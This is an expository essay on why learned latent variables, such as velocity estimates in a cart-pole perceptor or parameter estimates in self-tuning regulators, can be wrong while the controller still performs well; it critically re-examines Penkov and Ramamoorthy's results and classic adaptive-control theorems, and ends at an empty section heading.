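# Why learned latent variables can fail to match real quantities that the controller does not need

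## How training ties a latent variable to a real quantity, and when it does not

A latent variable is a number that a learned model computes from its observations and passes on to later parts of the system. Engineers often give these numbers physical names. For example, a neural network in a robot might compute a number called "velocity" from camera images. Whether that number matches a real velocity depends on how the engineers trained the network. If the network learns only from how well the whole system performs, training pushes it to get right only what that performance depends on. Some of its outputs can then be badly wrong while the system works well.

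In the standard example, from *Learning Programmatically Structured Representations with Perceptor Gradients* (Penkov and Ramamoorthy, 2019), a network learned a cart-pole's position and angle from images but not its velocities, and the controller still balanced the pole. The mechanism is easier to see in a smaller system.

### From the state of the cart to the loss

Picture a cart on a straight track, with a camera watching from the side. A motor pushes the cart left or right, and the aim is to hold it at the middle. At each moment the cart has a true state, here its position and its velocity. The camera turns that state into an observation, say a short stack of images. The encoder, which is the part of the model that turns observations into latent variables, maps the images to two numbers, z1 and z2. The controller takes those two numbers and produces an action u, the force on the cart.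 (The controller may be a formula, a planner, a program or another network.) Finally, a loss scores the outcome, for instance by the cart's squared distance from the middle. The whole chain is:

state → observation → encoder → latent variables → controller → action → loss

The same argument applies in reinforcement learning, where training raises a score, usually the return (the total reward collected in one episode), instead of lowering a loss.

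This chain never gives the encoder the true position and velocity as labels to match. If z1 ends up tracking the cart's position, the later links must be the reason. Grounding is the tie between a latent variable and the real quantity it is supposed to represent.

Grounding concerns a particular trained encoder, while identifiability concerns whether the data and the training objective determine a quantity uniquely or allow several different answers that fit equally well. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) formally defines a statistical model as identifiable if two different parameter settings never produce the same distribution of observations. This depends on the model and not on the estimation method, so a better optimiser cannot make an unidentifiable model identifiable.

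One example is a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. Someone who watches the flips forever will learn the ratio but never μ or σ, because μ = 1 and σ = 2 give the same chance of heads as μ = 2 and σ = 4.

In cases like this, people say that the data determine the quantities "up to" some set of changes, here a common rescaling. Rescaling is usually harmless. If z1 gives the cart's position in feet instead of metres, a couple of measurements are enough to find the conversion. Rotation causes more trouble because it mixes the quantities. Suppose that, in suitable units, the encoder outputs (position − velocity)/√2 and (position + velocity)/√2. Together these numbers determine the state, and a controller trained with the encoder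 can undo the mixing, but neither number is the position. If position and velocity are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, the mixed pair has the same distribution as the original pair, so no test based only on the distribution can tell them apart.

In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) give the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one latent variable mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, a correction meant for the cup can also shift the knife. A model with this mixed variable may still predict the scene perfectly. To recover the individual variables, up to their order and sign, they also have to assume that no two variables in the world affect exactly the same set of observed quantities.

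### The gradient that reaches the encoder

Training changes the encoder's weights, θ, by following the gradient of the loss L. For a single observation, the chain rule gives

dL/dθ = Σᵢ (dL/du) · (∂u/∂zᵢ) · (∂zᵢ/∂θ)

with one term for each latent variable. The first factor is how much the loss responds to the action, the second is how much the action responds to the latent variable, and the third is how much the latent variable responds to the weights. If the controller ignores z2, then ∂u/∂z2 is zero and the whole term for z2 vanishes, however wrong z2 is. A force applied now also affects later images and later losses, so the gradient over a full episode has many more terms than this. But as long as z2 has no route to the loss except through the action, every one of the terms that passes through z2 contains the same zero.

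Many controllers, such as planners and programs with if-statements, have no useful derivative, so engineers can instead train the encoder with an estimator such as REINFORCE. The encoder outputs a probability distribution, the system samples latent values from it, and training makes the samples that preceded high returns more likely. If the system samples each latent variable independently, then for a given observation the return is unrelated to the sampled value of a variable that the controller ignores, and the update for that variable still averages to zero. Each single update is generally not zero, because it multiplies a random draw by a real return. *Factored Policy Gradients* (Spooner, Vadori and Ganesh, 2021) describes a parallel case, in which parts of an objective that a given part of the action does not influence "do not contribute to learning, but do contribute towards variance".

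So what value does an ignored latent variable take? The objective has no say in it, but several other things do.

An ignored quantity can remain partly readable from a trained network even if training did not put it there. One reason is initialisation, because a network with random weights already passes on a good deal of information about its input. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, showed an untrained image network pictures of large letters built out of small letters. A simple linear classifier reading one of the network's upper layers could identify either the large letter or the small ones more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. When they trained the network to recognise only one of the two, the other could be read less accurately, but still above chance.

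An encoder's latent variables share most of its weights, so an update that improves z1 also changes z2, in a way that may be unrelated to velocity.

Regularisers, the extra terms that engineers add to a loss to keep a model simple, are often weak next to the main objective, but where the main objective has no effect, nothing counteracts them. Weight decay, for example, will slowly shrink the weights that feed only z2, until z2 is close to a constant. Wang, Blei and Cunningham (2023), in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability*, prove an exact version of this for probabilistic models, in which each latent variable starts with a prior distribution p(z) and the data x update it. By Bayes' rule, the updated distribution, the posterior, is proportional to p(z)·p(x|z). If the probability of the data does not depend on z, p(x|z) is a constant factor and the posterior equals the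 prior. They also prove the converse. When the dependence is very weak, the posterior stays very near the prior.

The internal code that a network ends up with can depend on when training stops. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, kept training small networks long after their performance had levelled off. Their internal codes kept rotating slowly through arrangements that worked equally well for the task. The noise driving this drift came from the part of the input that the networks had learned to ignore, and the drift was faster when that part was larger or more variable.

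### Exact, weak and compensating insensitivity

An insensitive direction is a change to the latent variables that leaves the training objective unchanged or nearly so. A controller that ignores z2 altogether is the simplest case, and one can call it exact insensitivity. Real controllers more often use a variable a little, or use it only in combination with another. A two-variable example covers both. Let the controller be

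u = 10·z1 + 0.1·z2

and let the loss be the squared error in u. If z1 is too large by one unit, u is off by 10 and the loss is 100. If z2 is too large by one unit, u is off by 0.1 and the loss is 0.01, ten thousand times less. This is weak insensitivity. The gradient for z2 exists, but it is easily lost in noise. Suppose that the target for u carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A unit error in z1 then stands out in a single sample, while a unit error in z2 is no larger than the noise left after averaging a hundred samples.

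Now suppose z1 is too large by 0.1 and z2 is too small by 10. These errors change u by +1 and −1, so they cancel and the loss is zero. This is called compensating insensitivity. The controller uses both variables, and an error in either one alone would increase the loss, but combined errors along the direction (0.1, −10) do not. More generally, if c is any function of the image, an encoder that adds 0.1·c to the correct z1 and subtracts 10·c from the correct z2 has zero loss, and even unlimited noise-free data would not rule it out.

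Suppose for simplicity that gradient descent can adjust both variables directly, and that each starts one unit too large. Each step moves z1 a hundred times as far as z2, because the controller weights z1 a hundred times as heavily. When the loss reaches zero, the action is correct and z1 is off by about −0.01, but z2 is still off by about 0.99.

The coefficients mean little without units, because a variable's importance depends on its coefficient times the size of its likely errors. If z2 typically ranges over thousands and z1 over hundredths, then z2 is the variable that matters.

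Scientists who fit models to data have long known these patterns. In *Think before you fit*, Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) call identifiability and sensitivity "two sides of the same coin". They define a parameter as structurally identifiable if infinite noise-free data would determine it, and as practically identifiable if the available data determine it with acceptable precision. Exact and compensating insensitivity are structural failures, while weak insensitivity is a practical failure that more data can in principle fix. They also show that a combination of parameters can be well determined even when the individual parameters are not, and u is such a combination here.

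In biology, where large models are common, predictions usually seem to be only weakly sensitive to many of a model's parameters. *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026) describes models in which a few combinations of parameters strongly affect the predictions, while most others can vary by orders of magnitude with little detectable effect. Such a model can forecast well even if no one has measured most of its rates. For the same reason, accurate forecasts are weak evidence that its fitted rates are the real ones.

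Compensation is harder to spot than weakness, because each variable can look important when examined alone. In *Task-Aware Identifiability*, Jiao, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic measurement that depended on a target quantity and an unwanted one, and made the two affect the measurement in increasingly similar ways. They tracked the Fisher information about the target, which is roughly the reciprocal of the squared error a good estimator can reach. This information fell from 50 to about 0.8 when the unwanted quantity was unknown, but stayed high when it was known.

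### What the observations can determine, and what the training signal can

All of this supposes that the images contain the quantity in question. They may not, and Jiao and colleagues also state the general condition for that. Call two states equivalent if the observation mechanism gives them the same distribution of observations, and put all equivalent states into one group. (The collection of groups is the "observation quotient".) The observations determine a task quantity only if it has the same value throughout every group. In symbols, for a quantity h and any two states s1 and s2:

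if P(o | s1) = P(o | s2), then h(s1) = h(s2)

As Jiao and colleagues point out, the mathematics is standard. It is useful as a check before any training. With a single sharp image of the cart, all velocities at a given position fall into the same group, so the image can determine the position but not the velocity.

If two states produce identical inputs, neither more observations of the same kind nor a better encoder can separate them. In one experiment, the state consisted of two hidden coin flips, A and B, and each observation was a noisy reading of A alone. Going from one observation to 64 lowered the best possible error rate for A from 20% to about 5 in 100 million, but the rate for B stayed at 50%. Adding a second signal that depended on B lowered its error rate to about 5 in 100 million as well.

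The same reasoning applies to the training signal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses algorithms that infer a reward function from human behaviour or preferences. Many reward functions fit the same data, but the ambiguity is harmless if all of them agree on whatever the user wants to compute from them.

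The same reasoning applies to the cart, with encoders in place of reward functions. Training determines a latent variable only if all encoders that reach the same minimal loss give it the same value, apart from differences one has decided to tolerate, such as rescaling. In the two-variable example, these encoders give the same u but very different values of z2. That is fine for driving the cart, which needs only u, but not for showing z2 on a dashboard as the cart's speed or feeding it to a different controller. Whether z2 is good enough therefore depends on its use, which may change after training ends. Preston and colleagues warn that parameters that were unimportant in the training context can become critical when the model makes predictions outside it.

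### Probes and R²

To find out what a trained encoder has learned, researchers commonly use a probe, a small separate model that they fit afterwards to predict a real quantity from the frozen latent variables. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the latent variables plus a constant. The usual score for a continuous quantity is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the prediction explains:

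R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the prediction) / (variance of the quantity)

If the cart's velocity has a variance of 4 and the probe's mean squared error is 1, then R² is 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the mean scores 0. The score can be negative on new data.

A probe tests whether a quantity can be extracted from the latent variables, not whether the model's predictions or actions depend on it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats inferring the second from the first as a basic error. It also cautions that a low probe score does not prove the quantity is absent, since the probe may be too simple for the way the network encodes it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from parts of the network that no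 longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swapping the contents of certain parts between images flipped the answer, though probes recovered little about the count from those parts.

A linear probe also undoes rescaling and rotation, because its weights are fitted to the target. A probe that reads both of the mixed latent variables described earlier will recover velocity perfectly, even though neither variable is the velocity. Checking whether z2 is labeled correctly requires comparing z2 alone with the true velocity, allowing at most a change of scale and offset.

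A low R² for velocity may mean that the images did not contain the velocity, or that they did but the objective did not require it. Jiao and colleagues similarly split a system's total error into a part already missing from the observation, a part due to having too few observations, a part that the encoder loses, and a part due to the final learner. Training a new network on the raw images with true velocities as labels can distinguish the two explanations. If it predicts velocity well on new data, the images contained the information and the original encoder dropped it or never extracted it. If it fails despite ample data and capacity, the images more likely lacked the information.

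An encoder that sees one frame at a time needs a second frame to learn velocity. But if the controller ignores velocity, the second frame still provides no training incentive to learn it.

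## A cart-pole controller that balances without learning velocities

A cart-pole is a cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top. The pole falls over unless a controller keeps moving the cart underneath it, so the system is a popular test for control and learning methods. Its state consists of four numbers: the cart's position x, the cart's velocity ẋ, the pole's angle from vertical α, and the pole's angular velocity α̇.

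Penkov and Ramamoorthy tested a training method they call "perceptor gradients" on the cart-pole. They concluded that their network did not learn the velocities because balancing is not sensitive to them. That explanation fits the theory, but other published cart-pole results suggest it is incomplete.

### The experiment

Most researchers use the same simulated cart-pole. According to Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the simulator starts each episode with four random values between −0.05 and 0.05. The controller earns one point per step until the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 metres from the middle, or the episode reaches its limit. In the original version the limit is 200 steps, or four seconds at the simulator's rate of 50 steps per second.

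Perceptor gradients splits the system into a perceptor, which is an encoder (here a convolutional neural network), and a program, which is a controller that the engineer writes in advance. Training changes only the perceptor. The motivation for this split is that people often know how to solve a task once they have the right variables, but not how to extract them from images.

The perceptor receives four consecutive grayscale images, each 32 pixels high and 128 wide, so its input can reveal velocity. *POPGym* (2023), a collection of test problems with incomplete observations, notes that stacking four observations also recovers the missing velocities in Atari games such as Asteroids. The perceptor outputs a mean and a variance for each of the four state variables, and the system draws each variable from the normal distribution with that mean and variance.

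The program is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard design from control theory. It sets the force u to a weighted sum of the state variables, u = −Kσ, where σ is the list (x, ẋ, α, α̇) and K is a list of fixed weights called gains. The designer picks the gains that minimise a cost,

J = ∫ (σᵀQσ + uᵀRu) dt

where Q sets the penalty for being away from the upright, centred state and R sets the penalty for using force. Penkov and Ramamoorthy report K = [−1, −2.25, −30.74, −7.07], which gives

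u = x + 2.25ẋ + 30.74α + 7.07α̇

The simulator accepts only a push of fixed strength to the left or right, so the program pushes right if u is positive and left otherwise.

These gains do not match the stated penalties of 1,000 for each state variable and 1 for force. Because the cart's position does not affect any of the forces in this model, the first gain must have size √(Q/R), or about 31.6. A first gain of −1 corresponds to equal penalties. The printed gains still give a sensible controller, and the arithmetic below assumes that the program used them.

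Training uses REINFORCE, the estimator described in the previous section, with a baseline added. After each episode, the system calculates the return from each step onward and subtracts the baseline, a second network's estimate of that return. The update then favours draws that did better than expected. Penkov and Ramamoorthy prove that the method works with any program that produces an action in finite time.

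With the fixed program, the average reward came close to the maximum of 199 after about 3,000 iterations. Learning took about 7,000 iterations when a single trainable layer replaced the program, but the reward varied less.

They then compared the perceptor's outputs with the true state over an episode. Position and angle matched very closely, but neither velocity did, and the perceptor's variance for both velocities was large. They found that the controller could balance the system "even if the velocities are not taken into account". They inferred that the perceptor had not tied its velocity outputs to the corresponding patterns in the images because performance did not depend on the velocities.

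### Why the variance stayed large

The large variance is a direct consequence of how REINFORCE works. Take one output with mean μ and standard deviation s. Each draw is z = μ + sε, where ε is a standard normal random number. Let A be the return minus the baseline. For this draw, the update pushes μ and log s by amounts proportional to

A·ε/s for the mean, and A·(ε² − 1) for log s

(The logarithm is convenient because s must stay positive.) If the variable does not affect the return, A is unrelated to ε. The average of ε is 0 and the average of ε² is 1, so both pushes average to zero, and training guides neither the mean nor the variance of an ignored variable.

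Now suppose the return does depend on the variable, and falls off as a(z − z*)² around some best value z*. The average pushes become

−2a(μ − z*) for the mean, and −2as² for log s

The same number a, which measures how much the return depends on the variable, controls how fast the mean moves towards z* and how fast the variance shrinks towards zero. If a is tiny, both changes are so slow that the noise in individual updates can swamp them. The loss that Penkov and Ramamoorthy used for the cart-pole contains only the REINFORCE term and a term for training the baseline, so nothing else in it would reduce the variance.

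The variance therefore does not measure uncertainty in the usual sense. A network trained on labelled examples to maximise the probability it gives to the correct velocities does best when its variance matches its typical squared error, so a large variance indicates an unreliable estimate. Under REINFORCE, the variance shrinks wherever noise reduces reward, even if the images are ambiguous, and it can stay large for a quantity that is plainly visible.

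The large variance is better evidence for Penkov and Ramamoorthy's explanation than the mismatch. A network might fail to match the true velocity for many reasons. But if random noise in the velocity outputs had lowered the reward much, training should have reduced that noise, as it evidently did for position and angle.

### How much the controller uses velocity

The formula for u does include both velocities, and their gains are not small. Suppose the cart stands still in the middle and the pole tilts right by 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. The angle then contributes 30.74 × 0.05 ≈ 1.54 to u, so the program pushes right. But if the pole is already swinging back towards vertical, α̇ is negative, and the fourth term has the opposite sign to the third. The push reverses when α̇ falls below −1.54/7.07, or about −0.22 radians per second.

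The pole regularly reaches such speeds. A teaching demonstration from Imperial College London lists the simulator's physics as a 10-newton push, a 1-kilogram cart, and a 0.1-kilogram pole with a half-length of 0.5 metres. With these numbers, a one-step push changes the pole's angular velocity by about 0.29 radians per second and the cart's velocity by about 0.2 metres per second. The table shows how much each variable contributes to u at values typical of the start of an episode.

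| Variable | Weight in u | Example value | Contribution to u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart position | 1 | 0.05 m | 0.05 |
| Cart velocity | 2.25 | 0.2 m/s | 0.45 |
| Pole angle | 30.74 | 0.05 rad | 1.54 |
| Angular velocity | 7.07 | 0.29 rad/s | 2.05 |

Angular velocity matters at least as much as the angle for the choice of push, and a large error in it will often flip the push from right to left. Penkov and Ramamoorthy must therefore be claiming that the return is insensitive to such errors, even though the push is not. Some wrong pushes do little harm, because the controller can correct the pole a fiftieth of a second later and the episode ends after four seconds. Penkov and Ramamoorthy give no figures for how much the return falls when the velocities are missing or wrong.

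The perceptor learned the cart's position well, even though the table shows that position has by far the smallest influence on the push at the start of an episode. Its influence grows if the cart drifts, and at 1 metre from the middle it contributes as much as a tilt of 0.03 radians. Even so, the sizes of these contributions alone do not predict which variables the perceptor learned. Position has the further advantage of being easy to see in an image.

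### Balancing with the angle alone

If balancing did not require velocity, a controller that ignores velocity should do well. With both velocities set to zero, Penkov and Ramamoorthy's program pushes right whenever x + 30.74α is positive. Near the start of an episode, x is at most 0.05 metres, which shifts the switching angle by less than 0.002 radians. The program then almost matches the simple rule of pushing in the direction the pole leans.

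The online training company CloudxLab has published a test of that rule in which the longest of 500 episodes lasted 68 of the 200 possible steps, or less than a second and a half. *Chapter 18*, a teaching notebook on reinforcement learning, includes the same rule and then trains a tiny network that reads all four state variables. That network averaged 199.6 of the 200 steps.

The rule fails because it has no damping. It keeps pushing the cart under the pole until the pole passes vertical, and by then the pole is moving fast and overshoots to the other side. Because the push reverses too late and the simulator works in discrete steps, each swing is a little larger than the one before. A controller that responds to angular velocity starts to brake before the pole reaches vertical.

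Some angle-only controllers work, but they obtain velocity in another way. HenryJia's *Solving OpenAI's Cartpole with a very simple PID controller in 35 lines* uses a controller that reads only the pole's angle. It combines the angle with its accumulated sum and its rate of change, and gives the rate of change the largest weight (0.5, against 0.1 for the angle). The controller stores the previous error, so it can calculate the rate of change without a separate velocity reading.

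A result from *POPGym* supports the same conclusion. One of its tasks hides the cart's position and the pole's angle and shows only their velocities. A network without memory nearly solved the easy version using those velocities and the current time-step number. The researchers had not expected this, because the time step is not enough to work out the position.

So Penkov and Ramamoorthy's system probably used some velocity information to balance the pole for 200 steps. But a controller can balance the pole even when its velocities are badly wrong. The blog post *simple algoritms for solving cartpole* describes a search that draws four random weights between −1 and 1, one for each state variable, and tries them for an episode. It took 13.53 attempts on average to find weights that lasted 200 steps. In *The Difficulty of Cartpole* (2020), 50 of 2,000 untrained neural networks got a perfect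 score. That post also points out that a network that could balance for 250 steps gets the same score as one that could balance for 1,000, because the episode ends at 200. A full score is therefore little guide to the exact weight a controller gives each variable, or to the accuracy of its velocity estimates. Halving a velocity estimate has the same effect on u as halving its weight.

The perceptor could have passed on enough velocity information in at least two ways, even though its velocity outputs looked wrong. One is that the outputs may have been inaccurate but still useful. A noisy, wrongly scaled output will not match the true angular velocity on a plot, but it can provide some damping if it usually has the right sign.

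The other possibility is that the "angle" output contained some velocity. The terms 30.74α + 7.07α̇ equal 30.74 × (α + 0.23α̇), so the controller responds roughly to where the pole will be in 0.23 seconds if it keeps its present speed. A perceptor that sees four frames could output a slightly advanced angle instead of the current one. This is the compensating insensitivity described in the previous section, in which errors in two variables cancel. By a rough calculation, advancing the angle by only one or two steps would stop most of the growth in the swings. When the pole turns at 0.3 radians per second, this would change the angle output by only 0.006 to 0.012 radians, which would be hard to see on a plot. Penkov and Ramamoorthy's results do not show whether either of these happened.

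The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's. Large errors in the outputs called velocities need not reduce return much over 200-step episodes, but the system as a whole probably still needed some information about velocity.

### Whether the velocities were hard to see

Low sensitivity may explain the poor velocity outputs, but velocity may also have been hard to extract from these images. Four frames cover three steps, or 0.06 seconds. If the image's 128-pixel width covers the 4.8 metres of permitted track, each pixel represents 3.75 centimetres. A cart moving at 0.2 metres per second then shifts by about a third of a pixel between the first frame and the last. At 0.29 radians per second, the tip of the pole moves by about half a pixel relative to the cart. Shading at the edges of an object can reveal such small shifts, but the signal is faint. The cart's position, by comparison,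 can change by tens of pixels.

For comparison, Penkov and Ramamoorthy trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses images into a few latent variables and then reconstructs the images from them. Its loss also includes a penalty, with weight β, that pulls the distribution of the latent variables towards a fixed one. The β-VAE had the same encoder architecture as the perceptor but no controller or reward, and it learned from 100 episodes that the trained perceptor had controlled. They then used linear regression to predict the true state from its latent variables.

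The β-VAE captured some of the position and angle, though much less precisely than the perceptor did. It missed both velocities, and its small variances understated its errors. These results are for β = 0.1. Researchers usually set β above 1 to encourage the latent variables to be independent, but here that made the penalty too strong. Independence is also a poor assumption for this system, because the cart's position and the pole's angle depend on each other.

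The β-VAE had no controller that could work without velocity, so its failure suggests that the perceptor failed to learn velocity partly because velocity is hard to extract from the images. This is weak evidence, because a reconstruction loss is also insensitive to some errors in the latent variables. If the velocity moves the edges in the images by less than a pixel, a reconstruction with the wrong velocity is almost as good as one with the right velocity. Learning velocity would then have barely reduced the β-VAE's loss, as with the perceptor. The β-VAE's training episodes also came from a controller that kept the pole nearly upright, which may have limited the range of velocities in the data.

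Penkov and Ramamoorthy do not report training the same encoder with the true velocities as labels, the more decisive test described in the previous section.

### What the labelled episode contributed

The close match for position and angle also needs some interpretation, because Penkov and Ramamoorthy transformed the perceptor's raw outputs before comparing them with the true values. They used a linear transformation, fitted to one episode with known true states, because in their view the state that minimises the controller's cost is defined only up to scale and rotation.

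Their argument, in an appendix, concerns the cost J. If Q is the same number λ for all four variables, the state's contribution to the cost is λσᵀσ, which is λ times the squared length of σ. A rotation M does not change the length of a list of numbers:

(Mσ)ᵀ λ (Mσ) = λ σᵀMᵀMσ = λσᵀσ

Rescaling σ multiplies this term by a constant, which they say leaves the location of the optimum unchanged.

This is correct for the state's part of the cost, but the perceptor learned from the reward that the program earned with fixed gains, not by minimising J. A rotation generally changes the program's output. For example, the rotation that puts −α in the position slot and x in the angle slot leaves the sum of squares the same. But if the cart is at the middle and the pole leans right by 0.05 radians, with both velocities zero, the program now computes u = −0.05 instead of +1.54, so it pushes left and the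 pole falls. The engineer would have to rotate the gains as well to compensate, but they were fixed.

If the perceptor multiplies all four outputs by the same positive number, u keeps its sign and every push stays the same, so reward cannot determine the outputs' overall scale.

Even with the gains fixed, the four outputs can vary in ways unrelated to rotation without changing the pushes. The program uses only the sign of one weighted sum, and many different sets of four outputs produce the same sum. In the extreme case, a perceptor could output x + 2.25ẋ + 30.74α + 7.07α̇ in the position slot and zero in the other three. Its pushes would be exactly right, but none of its outputs would be the quantity in its label. The reward therefore doesn't determine even the position and angle outputs separately.

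The real perceptor must have kept position and angle apart, because no rotation and rescaling could have recovered both from a single number. But the result shows only that position and angle could be recovered from the four outputs after a fitted transformation. This is a weaker finding than that the first output was the position and the third was the angle. The transformation has seven adjustable numbers, six angles for the four-dimensional rotation and one for the scale. One episode has at most 200 steps, and neighbouring steps are very similar. Penkov and Ramamoorthy also do not state whether the episode in their plot was separate from the one they used for fitting.

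The transformation also affects how to read the velocity results, because a rotation with one common scale cannot correct a single output that is too large or too small relative to the others. An angular velocity output that was informative but had the wrong relative scale would still look like a mismatch. Computing an R² for each velocity, with its own scale, would have shown how much information the outputs contained.

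### Orientation in the Minecraft task

Penkov and Ramamoorthy found a similar pattern in a second task, in which velocity plays no role. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid in a Minecraft-like world and must reach a random goal square and face a given direction. The perceptor takes one colour image and outputs the agent's column, its row and one of four orientations. The program is A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. It plans a route from the perceived pose to the goal, takes the first action, and plans again at the next step.

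The agent gets 1 point for moving closer to the goal, 5 for reaching the square, and 5 for turning to the correct orientation, and it loses half a point per step. The perceptor's average reward came close to the optimum of about 11.35 in 2,000 iterations. A network without the planner needed more than 30,000 iterations to approach 10.

The perceptor mostly identified the agent's pose correctly but made some errors, especially about orientation. Penkov and Ramamoorthy explain that orientation has little effect on performance because the agent can move to any neighbouring square whichever way it faces. Orientation still matters somewhat, since the final turn is worth 5 points, but an error at one step typically does little harm because the planner makes a new plan at the next.

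This task also offers a cleaner comparison than the cart-pole. In the main version, the perceptor was also trained to let a decoder reconstruct the image from its three outputs. The decoder needs the orientation to draw the agent correctly. When Penkov and Ramamoorthy removed the decoder, the perceptor became slightly better at locating the agent but worse at identifying its orientation. Both versions used the same images and planner, and a single image is enough to show which way the agent faces. The loss of accuracy therefore most likely came from the change in the training objective, not from missing information in the images.

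## Adaptive controllers that regulate well with wrong parameters

Control engineers encountered this problem decades before anyone trained an image encoder through a controller, and in a form simple enough to work out by hand. An adaptive controller estimates the parameters of the system it controls, called the plant, while it runs. These parameters are constants that describe how the plant responds. In the simplest case, the controller measures the plant's output directly and needs no encoder. Its parameter estimates can settle on wrong values even while it controls the plant as well as any controller could.

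### The self-tuning regulator

Suppose the plant has one output y and one input u, and that at each step

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + w(t+1)

where w is fresh random noise with mean zero. Let a = 1.2 and b = 0.6. Without control, any deviation grows by 20% per step. The aim is to keep y as close to zero as possible, measured by its variance. The controller can't cancel w(t+1), because that noise has not yet occurred when it picks u(t). The best it can do is cancel the rest, which requires 1.2y + 0.6u = 0, or u = −2y.

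An engineer who does not know a and b can use a self-tuning regulator, which repeats three steps:

1. Estimate a and b from the past inputs and outputs, for instance by least squares, which picks the values that would have predicted the past outputs with the smallest total squared error.
2. Compute the control law as if the estimates â and b̂ were true: u = −(â/b̂)·y.
3. Apply u, measure the new output, and go back to step 1.

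Control engineers call the second step "certainty equivalence", because it ignores any doubt about the estimates. Åström reports in *Self-Tuning Regulators* (1975) that a simple self-tuning regulator needed no more than 30 lines of FORTRAN. Industrial users had applied such regulators to a paper machine and an ore crusher, and one regulator had steered a supertanker for more than a year.

Now suppose the estimates are 2.4 and 1.2, both twice their true values. Their ratio is still 2, so the control law is still u = −2y. Further data will not correct them either. Under this law u is always −2 times y, so the fitted model predicts

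â·y + b̂·(−2y) = (â − 2b̂)·y

This is zero for the true values, for 2.4 and 1.2, and for 0.2 and 0.1. All of these pairs fit the data equally well, however long the regulator runs. The data contain some information that separates a from b while the gain is still changing, but little more once the gain settles.

By contrast, the ratio k = â/b̂, which is the controller's gain, cannot stay wrong. For any fixed k, the fitted model predicts zero at every step, because the regulator sets u to produce that prediction. The real plant follows y(t+1) = (1.2 − 0.6k)·y(t) + w(t+1). Unless k is 2, each output is correlated with the next, so the predictions are systematically wrong and least squares moves the estimates. This depends on the noise, which keeps pushing y away from zero and so keeps revealing errors in the gain. The thesis *Stochastic adaptive system theory for identification, filtering, prediction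 and control* calls this "internal excitation".

The wrong parameters matter as soon as someone uses them for another purpose. Suppose an engineer freezes the estimates at 2.4 and 1.2 and tries to use them to hold the output at 5 instead of zero. The control law becomes u = (5 − 2.4y)/1.2. Substituting this into the real plant gives y(t+1) = 2.5 + w(t+1), so the output averages 2.5, half the target.

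### What the theorems guarantee

Åström and Wittenmark (1973), in *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, proved a general version for linear systems of any order with a single input and output. They showed that if the estimates converge, the resulting control law is the minimum variance law that an engineer would compute from the true parameters. They found this "somewhat surprising" because least-squares estimates stay biased even with unlimited data when the noise is correlated over time.

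Åström analyzes a small example in which the plant's noise is w(t+1) + c·w(t), so each disturbance partly carries over to the next step. The regulator fits a model that ignores this correlation and fixes b̂ at 1, so it learns only â. In the notation used here, the best gain is (a + c)/b, which is 2.5 when a = 1.2, b = 0.6 and c = 0.3. Because b̂ is 1, the gain equals â, so if â converges, it must converge to 2.5, more than twice the true a. This is because least squares can converge only to a gain that makes successive outputs uncorrelated. Only 2.5 and one other gain do this, and the other makes the system unstable. In Åström's simulation of such a plant, performance was very close to optimal after 50 steps.

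In *Adaptive control with the stochastic approximation algorithm*, Becker, Kumar and Wei (1985) studied a simpler update rule than least squares. They proved that the parameter estimates converge to a random multiple of the true parameters if no minimum variance controller of lower order exists. The limit differs from the true parameters with positive probability, and in some cases with certainty.

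After each step, the rule moves the estimates (â, b̂) along the direction (y, u), by an amount proportional to the prediction error. The regulator chose u to make â·y + b̂·u = 0, so (y, u) is at right angles to (â, b̂). By Pythagoras, a step at right angles to a vector can only make it longer. The true pair (1.2, 0.6) has length 1.34. If the estimates start at (3, 3), with length 4.24, they can never shrink to the true pair. They end up at least 3.16 times too large, although their ratio â/b̂ is exactly 2, the true value.

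In *A Robust Adaptive Minimum Variance Controller*, Praly, Lin and Kumar (1989) point out that parameter estimates that are all wrong by the same factor are harmless, because the control law uses only their ratios. They also note that proofs that the controller regulates well assume a linear plant of known order and noise that meets certain statistical conditions, including not being too strongly correlated over time. The plant must also be "minimum phase", which roughly means that the inputs needed to hold the output steady do not grow without limit.

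The choice of goal matters just as much. Suppose the regulator should minimise the average of y² + u², which penalises control effort as well as output variation. With the true parameters, the best law is about u = −1.06y, which gives an average of 3.11 times the noise variance. Now take the estimates â = 2.4 and b̂ = 1.4, for which the best law is u = −1.5y. Under this law, the estimated and real plants both follow y(t+1) = 0.3y(t) + w(t+1), since 2.4 − 1.4 × 1.5 and 1.2 − 0.6 × 1.5 are both 0.3. The false estimates therefore predict the output as well as the true parameters do, and the prediction errors give no basis for revising them. But the average of y² + u² is now 3.57 times the noise variance, about 15% higher than under the best law.

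Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, describe convergence to false parameter estimates as a general weakness of certainty equivalence, which chooses the control law as if the estimates were correct. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, similarly prove for a simple learning problem that the estimates settle at an uninformative, possibly wrong value with positive probability. Campi and Kumar also noticed that the plant described by the false estimates never has a lower optimal cost than the real plant. The control law is optimal for the estimated plant, which behaves exactly like the real one under that law. The estimated plant's optimal cost therefore equals the cost the regulator incurs, which cannot be lower than the real plant's optimal cost. To correct the error, they add a term to the least-squares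 criterion that slightly favours parameters with a lower optimal cost. They prove that this achieves the optimal long-run cost if the true parameters lie within known bounds.

### Persistent excitation

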